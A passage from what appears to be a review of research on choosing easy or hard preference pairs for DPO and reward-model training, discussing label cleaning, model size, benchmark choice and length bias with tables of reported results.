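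Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that wrong labels are not the main problem. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. This is a weak test, because swapping every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong before the swap, 70% would be wrong after it. Swapping only the labels that a strong reward model disagreed with raised win rates by less than a point, which is better evidence for their view. So is the oracle study, which the researchers designed to remove confounding factors and in which easy pairs still worked better.

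Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data by either removing suspicious pairs or swapping their labels. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four cleaned datasets and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average score for five of the methods, and higher is better.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
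| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Swap the smallest reward gaps | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs GPT-4o disagrees with | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs most of six reward models disagree with | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap pairs most of six reward models disagree with | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

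Removing the pairs with the smallest signed gaps had mixed results, even though Yeh and Li removed whichever share between 10% and 40% worked best for each dataset. The majority vote worked much better, with the highest average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. It beat uncleaned data in 15 of 20 combinations of five language models and four datasets.

Removing pairs usually worked better than swapping their labels, and poor prompts may be the reason. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged, and many had prompts such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so no label would make the pair useful. A small or negative gap can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that both responses are poor, or that the responses differ in a subtle but real way, and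 only pairs of the last kind are worth keeping.

The cleaning benchmark measures overall quality, not reliance on shortcuts. If the six reward models and the model that scores the responses all rate long answers higher, cleaning could raise the scores by strengthening that bias.

### Model size

A pair that is too hard for a small model may be useful to a larger one. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset of 7,000 pairs, again adding pairs from easy to hard. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest (14 billion) did best with the easiest 81%. Wibisono and colleagues also found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for smaller models.

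Model size does not explain the results in favour of hard pairs. Qi and colleagues got those results with reward models of only 2 billion parameters, which should have been the least able to use hard pairs. The trend among the Qwen models was found in only that family, on one small dataset. If it continued, much larger models could train on nearly all correctly labelled hard pairs, but none of these studies tested that.

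### Reward models and language models

Reward models and language models trained with DPO learn from preference pairs in different ways, so different pairs might suit them. When the two responses in a pair are very similar, DPO can make both less probable. A reward model avoids this problem because it only scores responses. This would be a reason to remove hard pairs for DPO but keep them for reward models.

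The results do not follow that pattern. Lin and colleagues found an advantage for large gaps in both settings, and Wibisono and colleagues found one for easy pairs in all three of theirs. Qi and colleagues' hard pairs did better in DPO, where they beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. But they beat a random tenth of the data by only about one point on the length-controlled win rate, which is less than the sampling error of a single win rate with 805 prompts.

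The choice of what to measure matters more. Lin and colleagues' reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs whichever subset they trained on, but those trained on large gaps gave more widely separated scores and produced better language models. This fits a proof by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that even a perfectly accurate reward model provides little training signal for reinforcement learning if its scores for the language model's responses vary too little. A study that measures only reward-model accuracy could therefore miss the main benefit of large gaps.

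### The choice of benchmark

Even within a single study, the results can reverse from one test to another. On the Skywork data, training on hard pairs gives better results than training on the full dataset when measured on Chat-Hard, but far worse results on Reasoning. MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard, another test of chat responses, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

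AlpacaEval 2 is also a poor test of whether a small subset can replace a full dataset. In the DPO experiments of Qi and colleagues, models trained on a random 10% of the pairs scored within 1.5 points of models trained on the full data for all four datasets, and for Skywork the smaller sample did better. Matching the full data on this benchmark with a tenth of the pairs is therefore weak evidence for any selection method. On RewardBench, training on a random tenth of Skywork lowered the overall score by 6 points, so a good selection method had more room to improve on random selection.

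Results might differ again on newer tests. *RewardBench 2* uses new human prompts, whereas most other benchmarks reuse prompts from existing evaluations. Repeating the Skywork comparison on it would show whether the gain on Chat-Hard carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

### Whether large gaps reflect quality or length

None of these studies directly tested whether training on easy pairs makes a model rely more on length or other shortcuts. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that the longer response nearly always won in the pairs that were easiest for their reward models. If that is still true of newer datasets, training on the pairs with the largest gaps could improve a model's win rate mainly by making its answers longer.

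The length-controlled win rate is an indirect check. Gao and colleagues reported win rates with and without length control for their method, which keeps the easiest half of the pairs. Pang and colleagues later ran the same method in their own comparison. All the models in the table trained on UltraFeedback.

| Measured by | Model | Length-controlled, all pairs → easiest half | Raw, all pairs → easiest half |
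| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 15.1% → 27.1% | 12.5% → 28.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 18.2% → 24.9% | 15.5% → 25.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 5.1% → 3.9% | 4.7% → 5.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 9.4% → 8.9% | 16.8% → 30.4% |

In the original results, both win rates rose substantially, the raw rate more than the length-controlled one. In the later comparison, Llama-3-8B's raw win rate nearly doubled while its length-controlled win rate fell slightly, which suggests that longer answers account for most of the gain. The two groups used different judges, so their absolute numbers are not comparable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

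Length affects results for hard pairs too. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork were longer than average, and dividing each implicit reward by the response's length lowered the RewardBench total from 75.9% to 74.2%. To see how much length explained, they trained a reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. It scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for one trained on a random 10%, so selecting long pairs accounts for perhaps a quarter of the method's advantage. This control does not show whether the reward model trained on the selected pairs favours long answers.

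The large gain on Chat-Hard is more relevant, because many rejected responses in that category are polished but do not follow the instruction. A reward model that judged by surface features would often choose them. Lin and colleagues looked at other biases and found that reward models trained on pairs with large gaps were slightly less likely overall to favour sycophantic answers, though the results varied considerably with the share of data kept. To settle the question, researchers would need to train on both ends of the same ranking and test the models on pairs where the shorter response is clearly better.
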